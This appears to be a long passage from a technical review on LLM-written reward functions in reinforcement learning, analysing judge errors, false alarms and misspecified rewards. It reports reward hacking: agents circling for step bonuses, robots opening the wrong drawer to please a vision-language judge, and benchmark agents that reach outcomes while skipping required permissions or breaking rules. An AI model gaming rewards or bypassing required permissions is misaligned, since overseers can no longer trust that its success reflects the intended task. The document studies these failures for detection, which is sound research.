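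Claude Haiku 4.5 writes an extra reward to guide the agent. After a 500-episode trial, the model receives its own code, the success rate, the mean reward and any automatic warnings, along with a fixed list of common mistakes. One warning appears if the mean reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, which suggests that the agent is collecting reward without doing the task. Another appears if the mean reward and success rate are both below 0.1, which suggests that the extra reward is too weak. The model can revise the reward up to three times before a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

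The first warning is suited to detecting a fault called reward flooding. One reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps anywhere in the grid earned a whole point. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. High reward with low success is enough to reveal this fault, though a person watching a rollout would also notice it immediately.

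The model can also find such faults without a warning. In a printed example, the first reward gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of trials, which is too high to trigger either warning. The model still removed the bonus, and after further changes the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

Over ten runs, revision raised the average success rate on DoorKey from 58.3% to 97.6%, and on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 86.7%. The controls show how much of this the feedback can explain:

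| Version | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First reward | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First reward, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revised using numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three independent rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full system | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. The full system uses up to 4,500 episodes in total, but training on the first reward for the same number of episodes made no difference on DoorKey and closed less than half the gap to the full system on KeyCorridor.

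When the model received only the success rate and mean reward as feedback, it did worse on average than a system that wrote three rewards independently and kept the best. On KeyCorridor, its revisions scored below the average first reward.

Restoring the list of common mistakes, which is the same for every reward and contains no information about what the agent did, brought back most of the improvement. The warnings based on the trial added another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant. The full system's advantage over the best of three wasn't significant on either task.

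The KeyCorridor result is also unstable. A repeat with five runs averaged 55.2%, against 86.7% in the main experiment. On some other tasks, such as crossing a gap in lava, agents with no extra reward did better than those with a revised extra reward (64.4% against 54.4%).

### Giving the model the same information at the start

If the fixed list is useful, the model could have it before writing the first reward. In a test of this, both versions received the same list and a complete description of the environment. Each pair of runs also used the same first reward and random seed, so they differed only in whether the model could revise the reward after a trial.

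| Model | Task | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

When the prompt included the full description, Haiku's first rewards were about 21 points better on both tasks than in the main experiment, which used a shorter one. The loop there had therefore been partly repairing errors caused by a poor prompt. With the shorter description, for example, the model sometimes confused the numbers that stand for turning and moving forward. With the full description, the researchers found no invalid action numbers or undocumented fields in the rewards they evaluated.

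Revision raised the average in five of the six rows, but none of the differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is not strong evidence against feedback, because the test can't reach significance when revision changes only a few runs. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision helped in four runs and made no difference in the other six. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Four differences have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of signs, and only two of these, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed result. The p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125, the lowest possible with four changed runs, and correcting for six tests raises it to 0.75.

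DeepSeek's first rewards for DoorKey already succeeded 99.5% of the time, so revising them could barely improve the success rate. These tasks may be too easy to show whether feedback still helps capable models.

The researchers also compared their system with a simple search that used the same number of calls to Haiku and the same number of episodes. The model wrote two rewards, revised the better one twice without any warnings, and kept the best of the four. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey, against 94.6% for their system, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 46.5%. Again, neither difference was significant. The result raises doubts about the value of an explicit diagnosis, but it doesn't show that outputs are useless, because the search still uses training results to choose and revise rewards.

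### When the reward isn't the bottleneck

Revising a reward can help only if the reward is what limits performance. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* estimates how often this is so by splitting up the variation between runs. If f is the reward and Y is the result of training on it, then

Var(Y) = Var_f(E[Y | f]) + E_f(Var(Y | f)).

The first term measures how much the average result differs from one reward to another. The second measures how much results differ between training runs on the same reward. For each of four tasks, the researchers trained five rewards with each of five random seeds, for a total of 25 policies. They then estimated the share of the variance due to each source:

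| Task | Reward | Training seed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (simulated arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The unexplained part includes cases where a reward works well with one seed but not another. The researchers trained each pair only once, so they can't separate these cases from ordinary noise.

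On DoorKey, changing the reward affects results far more than repeating the training does, which fits with the large gains from revision there. On Hopper, a bad result is weak evidence about the reward. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the reward's share of the variation in results is 66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 63% on Hopper.

A small share of the variance for the reward also doesn't mean the reward is correct. The method measures differences between the rewards in the sample, so it can't detect a fault that they all have. If five level-design rewards all ignored walls, the policies trained on them might all produce unplayable levels at the same rate. The reward's share would then be close to zero, even though a reward that accounted for walls would solve the problem.

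The calculation also cannot detect the effect of training time, because all the policies for a task train for the same number of episodes. On Hopper, training time turned out to be the main limitation. With its standard reward, the robot averaged 453 points after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. The feedback loop also used 1,600 episodes, but 600 of them went to trials whose policies it discarded. Its final policy trained for 1,000 episodes and scored 525.

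This loop's warnings on Hopper were false alarms, which put it at a further disadvantage. But a version with different warnings averaged only 472 after the same 1,000 episodes of final training. Using the 600 trial episodes to continue training with the original reward would have been much better.

The opposite happened on DoorKey, where training without an extra reward for 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000 raised the success rate only from 2.3% to 4.7%. Before revising a reward, a designer can train for longer on the current one and see whether the problem goes away. This check takes about as much compute as a round of the loop and would have prevented several unnecessary revisions on Hopper.

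### A fault in the surrounding code

More training won't help if the fault is in the software that connects the reward, the policy and the environment. Luan and colleagues found such a fault in their Connect Four experiments by tracing how the system used the reward and chose each move.

In the first three training runs, a language model trained with an extra reward for individual moves won 65 of 180 games, while one trained without it won 75. All ten extra wins came from repeats of the same game, so the gap is weak evidence that the extra reward was harmful. In that game, both models played the same first 18 moves and reached a position in which either of two columns would win immediately. The model trained without the extra reward chose one of them. The other model proposed a column that was already full and used up its three attempts, so the software chose a legal move for it. That move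 didn't win, and the model went on to lose.

Luan and colleagues replayed the game up to that point, substituted a winning move, and confirmed that this change alone would have won the game. They found 20 losses that the same change would have turned into wins, but all 20 came from the same board position, so they are evidence of only one fault.

The policy also contributed to the problem by proposing a full column, and one position isn't enough to tell whether the extra reward had made that more likely. But rewriting the reward would have been an odd fix when the software could check for a winning move.

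The policy often received no extra reward, because the system looked up each move in a table of scores prepared in advance and added nothing if the move wasn't there. In the first three training runs, lookups found a score only 34% of the time for a conventional neural network and 43% for the language model. Correcting every score in the table would therefore not have affected most of the moves in training.

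Some rewards fail to help even though they reach the policy and influence it. In the experiment with rule-based rewards described earlier, the reward didn't help, but reversing its sign almost eliminated wins, so the policy was responding to it.

Luan and colleagues also replaced the faulty training procedure described earlier with one that trained the model on its own moves. In three new pairs of runs, the models trained with the extra reward won 33 of 60 games, and those trained without it won 39 of 60. Correcting the training procedure therefore didn't make the extra reward useful, although three pairs are too few to show that it was harmful.

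These checks distinguish faults that look the same in the final results, but they depend on detailed records and on people deciding what to investigate. Luan and colleagues have not measured how often the checks miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

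## Whether the outputs are read correctly

Every loop described so far acts on a judge's reports, but few of the experiments measured how often the judge was wrong. A wrong report can do more harm than a wasted round, since the model may remove a reward term that was working or keep a bad reward because the judge passed the policy's outputs.

Suppose a story requires the player to meet a bat, and the only bat in the finished level is behind a wall. A judge could go wrong in four ways:

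| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misperceiving the output | The judge reports that the player meets the bat |
| Misremembering the intent | The judge complains that the level has no scorpion |
| Naming the wrong cause | The judge blames a small bonus for bats, when the reward ignores walls |
| Proposing a repair that nobody can carry out | The judge wants a reward for moving the door, which the policy can't move |

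Feedback is hallucinated when the judge misperceives an output or invents a cause. The other two errors can occur even when the judge describes the level accurately, so a clearer picture of the level wouldn't prevent them.

### An example of faulty feedback

Baek and colleagues print one language-model response from the feedback step of PCGRLLM, their level-design system. According to this response, the levels lack a balanced mix of monsters, and bats, scorpions and spiders are all required. But the story in the same supplement requires only a bat, and the prompt includes an instruction to minimise other monsters.

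The reward already had a penalty for imbalance, and the model triples its weight. With B bats, S scorpions and P spiders, the new penalty after each edit is

0.3 × (|B − S| + |S − P| + |P − B|).

A level with one bat and no other monsters, which matches the story, now loses 0.6 points after every edit instead of 0.2. A level with one monster of each type loses nothing. This change would therefore push the next policy away from levels that match the story.

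The story and the response may not belong together, because the supplement doesn't identify them as coming from the same run. But the complaint doesn't fit any of the four stories in the experiments, since none of them requires a spider.

The mistake may come from the prompt. Baek and colleagues' pseudocode passes the task description to the feedback step, but the printed feedback prompt contains only the levels, the reward code and some general advice. If the task description was missing at this step, the model had to infer the intent from the code. The example reward in the supplement gives 5 points for having at least one of each monster, so a model given similar code could reasonably infer that all three were required. A judge that infers the intent from the reward can't detect where the two differ. Adding the task description to the prompt would be an easy fix.

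The model's output also lists hard-to-reach keys as a problem and adds a reward for placing keys and doors well. The new line calls a function named `evaluate_placement`, which a comment in the model's code describes as hypothetical. Nobody has written this function, so the code would crash if the system ran it as printed. The model does have a chance to recover, because the system passes the feedback back to it for writing the next reward. But even a working version couldn't improve the door's position, because the policy can't move the door.

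The complaint about keys might be true, but the response doesn't include the keys' levels or positions. If it had included a specific claim, such as that the key in row 4, column 9 of the third level had walls on all sides, a short program could have checked the claim before anyone changed the reward.

### When the model scores the levels

In PCGRLLM, feedback raised the results by 0.162 for tree search and 0.090 for graph search when the path-finding test guided the search, but lowered them by 0.211 and 0.056 when the language model's own scores guided it.

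As explained earlier, unequal starting scores exaggerate this contrast. The results also varied a lot between runs. In the main experiment, tree search with feedback but no self-alignment had a standard deviation of 0.189, larger than the 0.113 gap between the two final tree scores here.

If the model's scores did lead the search to the wrong reward, they probably ranked the rewards in the wrong order. Tree search only needs the best reward to score highest. If three rewards should score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the search still picks the right one. Comparing the model's scores with the path-finding scores on the same levels would show how often the model gets the order wrong, without any more training.

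### Levels as text or images

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the model gives better feedback when it sees a picture of the level instead of a grid of numbers. Under chain search, the average rose from 0.033 to 0.156 with the grid and from 0.031 to 0.157 with the picture. They conclude that the two work about equally well.

The text figures match the averages for the two monster stories in the main experiment, so this comparison probably leaves out the two treasure stories. Those stories depend more on the layout of walls and doors, which a picture seems most likely to help with. The text average also combines a drop in score from 0.064 to 0.011 on the bat story with a rise from 0.002 to 0.300 on the story with a bat and a scorpion.

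The results may be similar because the model reads both forms equally well, or because it makes little use of the levels in either form. The second explanation is plausible because, in the experiment on feedback quality, generic advice unrelated to the levels led to final scores nearly as high as specific feedback did. Showing the model some levels from a different reward would test this. If its revisions helped just as much, the feedback wouldn't depend on reading the levels.

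### A false alarm in every round

A simple program can also misjudge a policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* flags reward hacking when reward is high but success is low, which makes sense for a task with a clear finish.

The researchers also used the rule on two movement tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah (a simulated two-dimensional runner). These robots only have to keep moving forward, so they never reach a point that counts as success, and the software's success flag was always false. Since the mean reward could be around 2,000, the warning appeared in every round. The language model responded by removing reward terms that had been useful.

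The error was treating the lack of a success measure as a success rate of zero. The program applied its rule correctly, and the model followed the warning.

The researchers replaced the rule with one that compares the average return in the first half of a trial, R₁, with the average in the second half, R₂. The program now reports a decline if

R₂ < 0.9R₁

and stagnation if

|R₂ − R₁| < 0.05R₁.

The false hacking warnings stopped, but performance didn't clearly improve. HalfCheetah averaged 2,215 points with the new rule, 2,040 with the old one and 2,190 with the first reward, unrevised. Hopper did slightly worse with the new rule than with the old one. The researchers also rewrote the prompt for these tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rule.

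The new rule can also raise false alarms. A robot that already moves as well as it can will have a steady return, which counts as stagnation. When returns are negative, which is possible if the reward penalizes effort, the program can report a decline even though the return has improved. For example, if the average return rises from −100 to −95, the cutoff for a decline is 0.9 × −100 = −90, and the program reports a decline because −95 is below −90.

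### Did the warning also do harm on KeyCorridor?

The hacking warning can be wrong even on tasks with a clear finish. Suppose a reward gives an agent 0.3 for picking up a key and 0.3 for opening a door. An agent that has learned to do both, but not yet to reach the goal, never succeeds but earns 0.6. Because this is above the warning's cutoff of 0.5, the agent triggers the warning even though it is making good progress.

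The researchers think that false alarms like this hurt performance on KeyCorridor. They removed one warning at a time and repeated the experiment with three training seeds:

| Warning removed | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 71% |
| Reward hacking | 95% | 100% |
| Reward too weak | 64% | 100% |
| Learning has stalled | 97% | 18% |

When the hacking warning was removed, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. This 29-point rise could easily be chance, though we would also expect a rise if the warning had been causing unnecessary revisions. In the last row, success fell 53 points after the stalled-learning warning was removed, even though that warning could never have appeared in these trials. The program can report stalled learning only after more than 1,000 trial episodes, and these trials lasted 500.

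Results from another test conflict with this. Raising the reward cutoff from 0.5 to 1.0 should make false alarms less common, but average success on KeyCorridor fell from 53% to 48%, while on DoorKey it rose from 94% to 99%. These runs used up to five seeds per setting, and even with the standard settings, different sets of KeyCorridor runs averaged anywhere from 35% to 87%.

A more informative test would be to train policies on the rewards that triggered the warning, without revising them, and count how many succeed. This would measure the false alarm rate directly, without the noise from asking a language model for a new reward each time.

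Running longer trials before judging a reward might also reduce false alarms. On KeyCorridor, success averaged 40% when the trials lasted 500 episodes and 100% when they lasted 800, though each average again comes from only three seeds.

### How well a model judges robot videos

Several systems described earlier use vision-language models to judge videos of rollouts. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of one such judge while training a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks, opening a book and drawing a circle. The judge labels rollouts as successes or failures, and the policy then trains on the successes. As in the earlier systems, the judge has to determine what happened in the video, though VLAW doesn't use its labels to revise a reward.

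The judge is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a fairly small model that receives 16 frames from each video. The researchers fine-tuned it on real rollouts with known outcomes because the original model wasn't accurate enough. They also labelled 40 rollouts by hand and compared these labels with the model's direct yes-or-no answers:

| Correct label | Judge answered success | Judge answered failure |
|---|---|---|
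| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge missed 8 of the 18 failures and raised false alarms on 7 of the 22 successes. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 55% for a judge that called every rollout a success. These estimates are rough because there were only 40 rollouts, and the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 25% to 66%. A larger model might do much better.

As the policy improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the judge's rejections. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would wrongly reject about 29 successes and correctly reject about 6 failures, so more than 80% of its rejections would be wrong. A loop that revises the reward after every rejection would mostly respond to problems that don't exist. This could be one reason late revisions sometimes make a good reward worse.

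Guo and colleagues accept a rollout only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this confidence threshold substantially reduced the number of failures accepted as successes. But a stricter threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it can't recover the 7 successes that the judge had already rejected, and it may reject more successes.

This trade-off suits their system, which generates 500 synthetic rollouts per task in each round, enough that losing some good ones does little harm. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 75% for a version trained only on successful real rollouts. An unreliable judge can therefore be useful when it has plenty of data to filter.

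In an output feedback loop, a judge that rejects a good rollout can lead the model to change a reward that works. The designer might therefore want to revise the reward only when the judge is confident that the rollout failed. Testing this would require measuring how often the judge rejects good rollouts as well as how often it accepts failed ones.

Even a judge that reads every video correctly can be wrong about the outcome if the video is inaccurate. The synthetic rollouts in *VLAW* come from a learned simulator that predicts what the camera would see after each action. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations alone, the simulator predicted success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding the policy's own rollouts, including failures, to the fine-tuning data reduced this to 1 of 20.

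### Asking the judge more than once

Baek and colleagues suggest two ways to make a language model's scores more reliable, but tested neither. Designers could give the model examples for comparison, or ask it several times and keep the most common answer. The second method would need a higher sampling temperature than the 0 they used, because at 0 the model would usually give much the same answer each time.

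In a related test, the model saw earlier rewards and their scores before writing a new one. Good examples seemed to help and bad ones seemed to hurt, even though the model could see from the scores which were which, but none of the differences was significant.

Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, tested repeated judgements more thoroughly. A language model sees descriptions of two consecutive states and chooses the one closer to the goal. A neural network then learns a score u for each state from these choices, and the policy receives the change in score as its reward:

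r_t = u(s_t) − u(s_{t−1}).

The aim is for the reward to be close to zero when the model can't make up its mind. Suppose the model prefers state a to state b in a share c of its answers, and let d = u(a) − u(b). For this pair, the network minimises

−c log σ(d) − (1 − c) log σ(−d),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in PBRR. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = c, so

d = log(c / (1 − c)).

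If the model splits its answers evenly, d is 0 and moving between the two states earns nothing. With five answers, a 3–2 split gives a d of about 0.41 and a 4–1 split gives about 1.39. If all five agree, the formula sets no upper limit on d, so its value depends on how training constrains the network. Asking only once always produces full agreement, even when the model is guessing.

Lin tested this in a grid world with two locked doors by adding random errors to correct rankings. When the rankings were 60% accurate, collecting ten answers per pair raised the policy's performance from almost nothing to nearly optimal. This works because random errors cancel out. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the correct state will win on most pairs given enough answers, though by a small margin.

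A judge can also be 60% accurate by always getting the same 40% of pairs wrong. Its repeated answers about each pair would then all agree, and the method would give large rewards in the wrong direction on the pairs the judge gets wrong. The synthetic test doesn't cover this case. The case matters for output feedback because a judge that doesn't know the story, or can't see the wall in front of a bat, will probably make the same mistake each time.

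Lin also tested a real model, asking Mixtral, an older open-weight model, to rank each pair five times in two simpler grid worlds and two simulated control tasks. On all four, the policies that used these repeated rankings with the change-in-score reward trained fastest and earned the most. The comparison left out the grid with two locked doors, where Mixtral ranked only 60% of pairs correctly.

Asking five times also takes more queries, which could instead cover new pairs. That might work well, because training the network on many pairs at once already corrects some errors. In the simplest grid, Mixtral's rankings were 76% accurate, but the scores learned from them ranked 89% of pairs correctly. GPT-4 was at least 98% accurate in all three grids, so there were few errors for repeated questions to correct.

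Hopper is an example of how the wording of a question can cause a consistent error. Lin asked the models to compare the robot's speed in consecutive states, because the robot should learn to move forward without falling. Lin thinks the weaker models rewarded acceleration instead of steady forward movement. If so, asking the question more often wouldn't have helped. Using the learned score itself as the reward worked better for the weaker models.

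### Checking a repair before training

Other safeguards are meant to stop a bad repair before a policy trains on it. PCGRLLM limits the model to addressing one problem per round. Baek and colleagues didn't compare this with letting the model address several, and the model can still report a problem that doesn't exist. In the self-alignment prompt, they also instruct the model not to hallucinate, but they didn't test whether this has any effect.

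Running the code is more reliable for catching repairs that can't work as written. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a program tries each new reward on sample inputs and sends any error back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts. In the experiment that gave every model the same detailed prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 80 usable rewards and 29 rejected attempts. The program couldn't find the reward function in 14 of the rejected attempts, and 11 tried to import software the rules didn't allow. One used a name the code never defined, the same kind of mistake as calling `evaluate_placement`.

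This check would accept a reward for moving the door, because the code runs even though the policy can't move the door. To catch such terms, the system could also let a random agent edit some levels and record each reward term after every edit. If a term never changes within a rollout, the policy either can't affect it or will rarely do so by chance. PCGRLLM's self-alignment step already runs a random agent, but it summarises only the total reward, which could hide a term that never changes.

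## What acceptable outputs can hide

Even a judge that reads every output correctly can approve a misspecified reward, because the fault may not appear in the outputs the judge sees, or may appear there without lowering the success rate.

### Rare faults

Suppose a trained level editor seals the key behind a wall in 1% of its levels. A judge looks at 30 levels, the number Baek and colleagues average for each fitness score. The probability that at least one of them has the fault is

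1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26.

About three times out of four, the judge sees nothing wrong. The judge would need to see 299 levels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one sealed key.

By the same arithmetic, 30 good levels prove little. If a fraction p of levels have the fault, the chance of 30 clean levels in a row is (1 − p)^30. This drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, so the judge can rule out only rates above that with 95% confidence. If a studio published 1,000 levels on this evidence, more than 90 might be impossible to finish.

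Small samples are mainly a problem when the judge is a person, a large model or a slow simulation. The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the conditions in which the designer will use the policy, and more samples from other conditions would not help.

Choosing which outputs to inspect can be more efficient than sampling at random. ITERS shows the user the ten rollouts with the highest reward, which is a good way to find behaviour that is rewarded by mistake. But this has no advantage over random sampling when the reward function neither rewards nor penalises a flaw. For example, a reward function that doesn't account for walls gives sealed levels no extra points, so they would be no more common in the top ten than among the other outputs.

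Language-model developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since a model that passes a small test may then answer billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But the method can only forecast faults that somebody has already identified.

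### What the end state leaves out

A good end state can hide that the policy reached it in a bad way, as with the thrown package. Recent tests of language-model agents give some idea of how often this happens.

In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents have to follow rules when acting on behalf of patients. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. They lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or sent a message without the required evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88. Some runs had more than one of these problems. The share of apparently successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest.

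A judge who saw only the outcomes would pass all 921 runs. If a designer trained a policy with a reward based only on those outcomes, asking for permission would not increase the reward. With discounting, skipping the request would increase it, because the shorter run reaches the outcome sooner.

The full record of a run reveals such problems, but it also contains many rule violations that may not matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a broken rule in 48 of 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a perfect outcome score. The most common violation across all the model's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but often did not affect the outcome. A judge therefore needs to know which rules the designer cares about as well as what the policy did.

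### Successes and failures that rise together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a fault that a judge could miss even with complete and accurate records. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model that receives the instruction and eight frames of a rollout, and estimates the probability of success.

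The upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the task failed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Luo and colleagues took these measurements from the simulator, so the labels didn't depend on Robometer.

They started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. They then trained copies of it on different rewards, with these average changes in percentage points:

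| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row's change in wrong-drawer failures is within the margin of error. The starting policy, training algorithm and number of rollouts were the same, so the difference must come from the reward models.

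A designer who correctly labelled every rollout as a success or a failure would see failures fall from about 83% to 73% under Robometer. An output feedback loop that used the success rate as its fitness score would count this as progress. But some of the successes weren't what the designer wanted, because a rollout could count as a success even if the robot opened both drawers. Over eight training runs with Robometer, success rose by 10.0 points, but only 4.8 of these came from rollouts in which the robot moved the upper drawer little or not at all. With the simulator's measure, success rose by 14.5 points, of which 10.8 came from such rollouts.

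Testing Robometer before training would probably have reassured the designer too. A standard test measures the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts, but 0.539, barely better than chance, when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone.

The overall figure looks good because wrong-drawer failures made up only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer distinguished these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average:

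0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the average would still have been about 0.76.

Robometer seems to detect that the robot is opening a drawer, but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts in which the robot opened the middle one. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell close to zero.

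### Why training increased the wrong-drawer failures

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of training. A policy π earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so training maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL measures how much the two policies' rollouts differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each rollout τ by exp(r(τ)/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

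π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

For a rough version of the drawer task, suppose Robometer gives 0.6 to every success and every wrong-drawer failure, and 0.1 to everything else. With β = 0.5, the shares change as follows:

| Outcome | Share before | exp(score/β) | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 3.32 | 0.564 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.32 | 0.465 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.22 | 0.843 | 45% |

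The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 1.872. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow by about 77%, while the share of rollouts in which little happened shrinks. For this to happen, Robometer only has to score the wrong drawer above no drawer, not above the right one. If it gave wrong-drawer failures a score of 0.1 instead, their share would fall to 11% and the share of successes would rise to 36%.

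With a large β, which keeps the policy close to where it started, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace. With a small β, the highest scores matter most. Suppose wrong-drawer failures score 0.7 and successes still score 0.6. At β = 0.5, each makes up about 29% of rollouts, up from 17% for successes. At β = 0.05, wrong-drawer failures make up 86% and successes fall to 14%. A designer who stopped at β = 0.5 would see that success had risen and have no sign that further optimisation would reduce it.

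Something similar happened in a restricted version of the experiment, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into the network that controlled the arm. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The simplified model is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. For the main Robometer experiment, it predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-drawer failures, while the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points. The model can only redistribute rollouts that the starting policy already produces, while real training also creates new behaviour.

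### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so Luo and colleagues could test it on another task before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the alternative to stacking the right cube was stacking the decoy. The test therefore depended on which of these two outcomes scored higher.

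Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when the decoy occupied that position. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% with the decoy there, and reduced them from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. They also correctly predicted no increase in an arrangement that included a blue decoy during training. Success reached 88% and 84% in the last two arrangements, so someone who tested only one of them would have thought Robometer was an excellent reward.

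A designer can also use the rule to check a reward before training. The designer runs the starting policy, sorts its failures by kind, scores all the rollouts with the proposed reward, and looks for a kind of failure that scores higher than the rollouts it would replace. This took 120 to 512 labelled rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, though they made two of the predictions after training.

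This case supports inspecting outputs, because the starting policy was already opening the wrong drawer and the fault in Robometer became obvious once the researchers separated those rollouts from the other failures. However, somebody had to think of "wrong drawer" as a separate category, and the check can't detect a behaviour that the starting policy never produces.

### Removing the credit for the wrong drawer

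Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images Robometer received. After each rollout, a program restored the simulator states for the eight frames, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. In a wrong-drawer rollout, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for these failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed.

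Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them.

Luo and colleagues also tried a more obvious repair, which gave no reward whenever another object had moved by more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also moved another drawer that far, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A judge who had correctly identified the problem might well have proposed the same rule, and would have discovered the mistake only by training again.

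The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The differences in success among the three trained groups could be due to chance. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's measure is less likely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

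The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator in which a program can move objects back. It also assumes that the robot never has to move anything the instruction doesn't mention. If a box blocked the drawer and the robot pushed it aside, the new frames would still show the box in the way.

### Policies too weak to reveal the fault

Some faults in a reward don't appear in any output until the policy becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for tasks in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and scored each policy with the true reward.

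One proxy was the traffic reward described earlier, which increases with average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge cars onto the highway while slowing the traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the merging cars. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the ones left waiting. A judge who watched only a smaller network's policy would have seen cars merging normally, and could not have learned from this what a larger network would do with the same reward.

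More capable policies ended up with a lower true reward under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those, the drop was sudden, so it was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. The true reward also fell with longer training in Riverraid, where a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying had improved it at first. In traffic control, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

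The other four proxies didn't cause this harm. For example, when Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks also earned more points in the game, because the plane survived long enough to pass more checkpoints. So a fault in the written reward doesn't always become more damaging as the policy improves.

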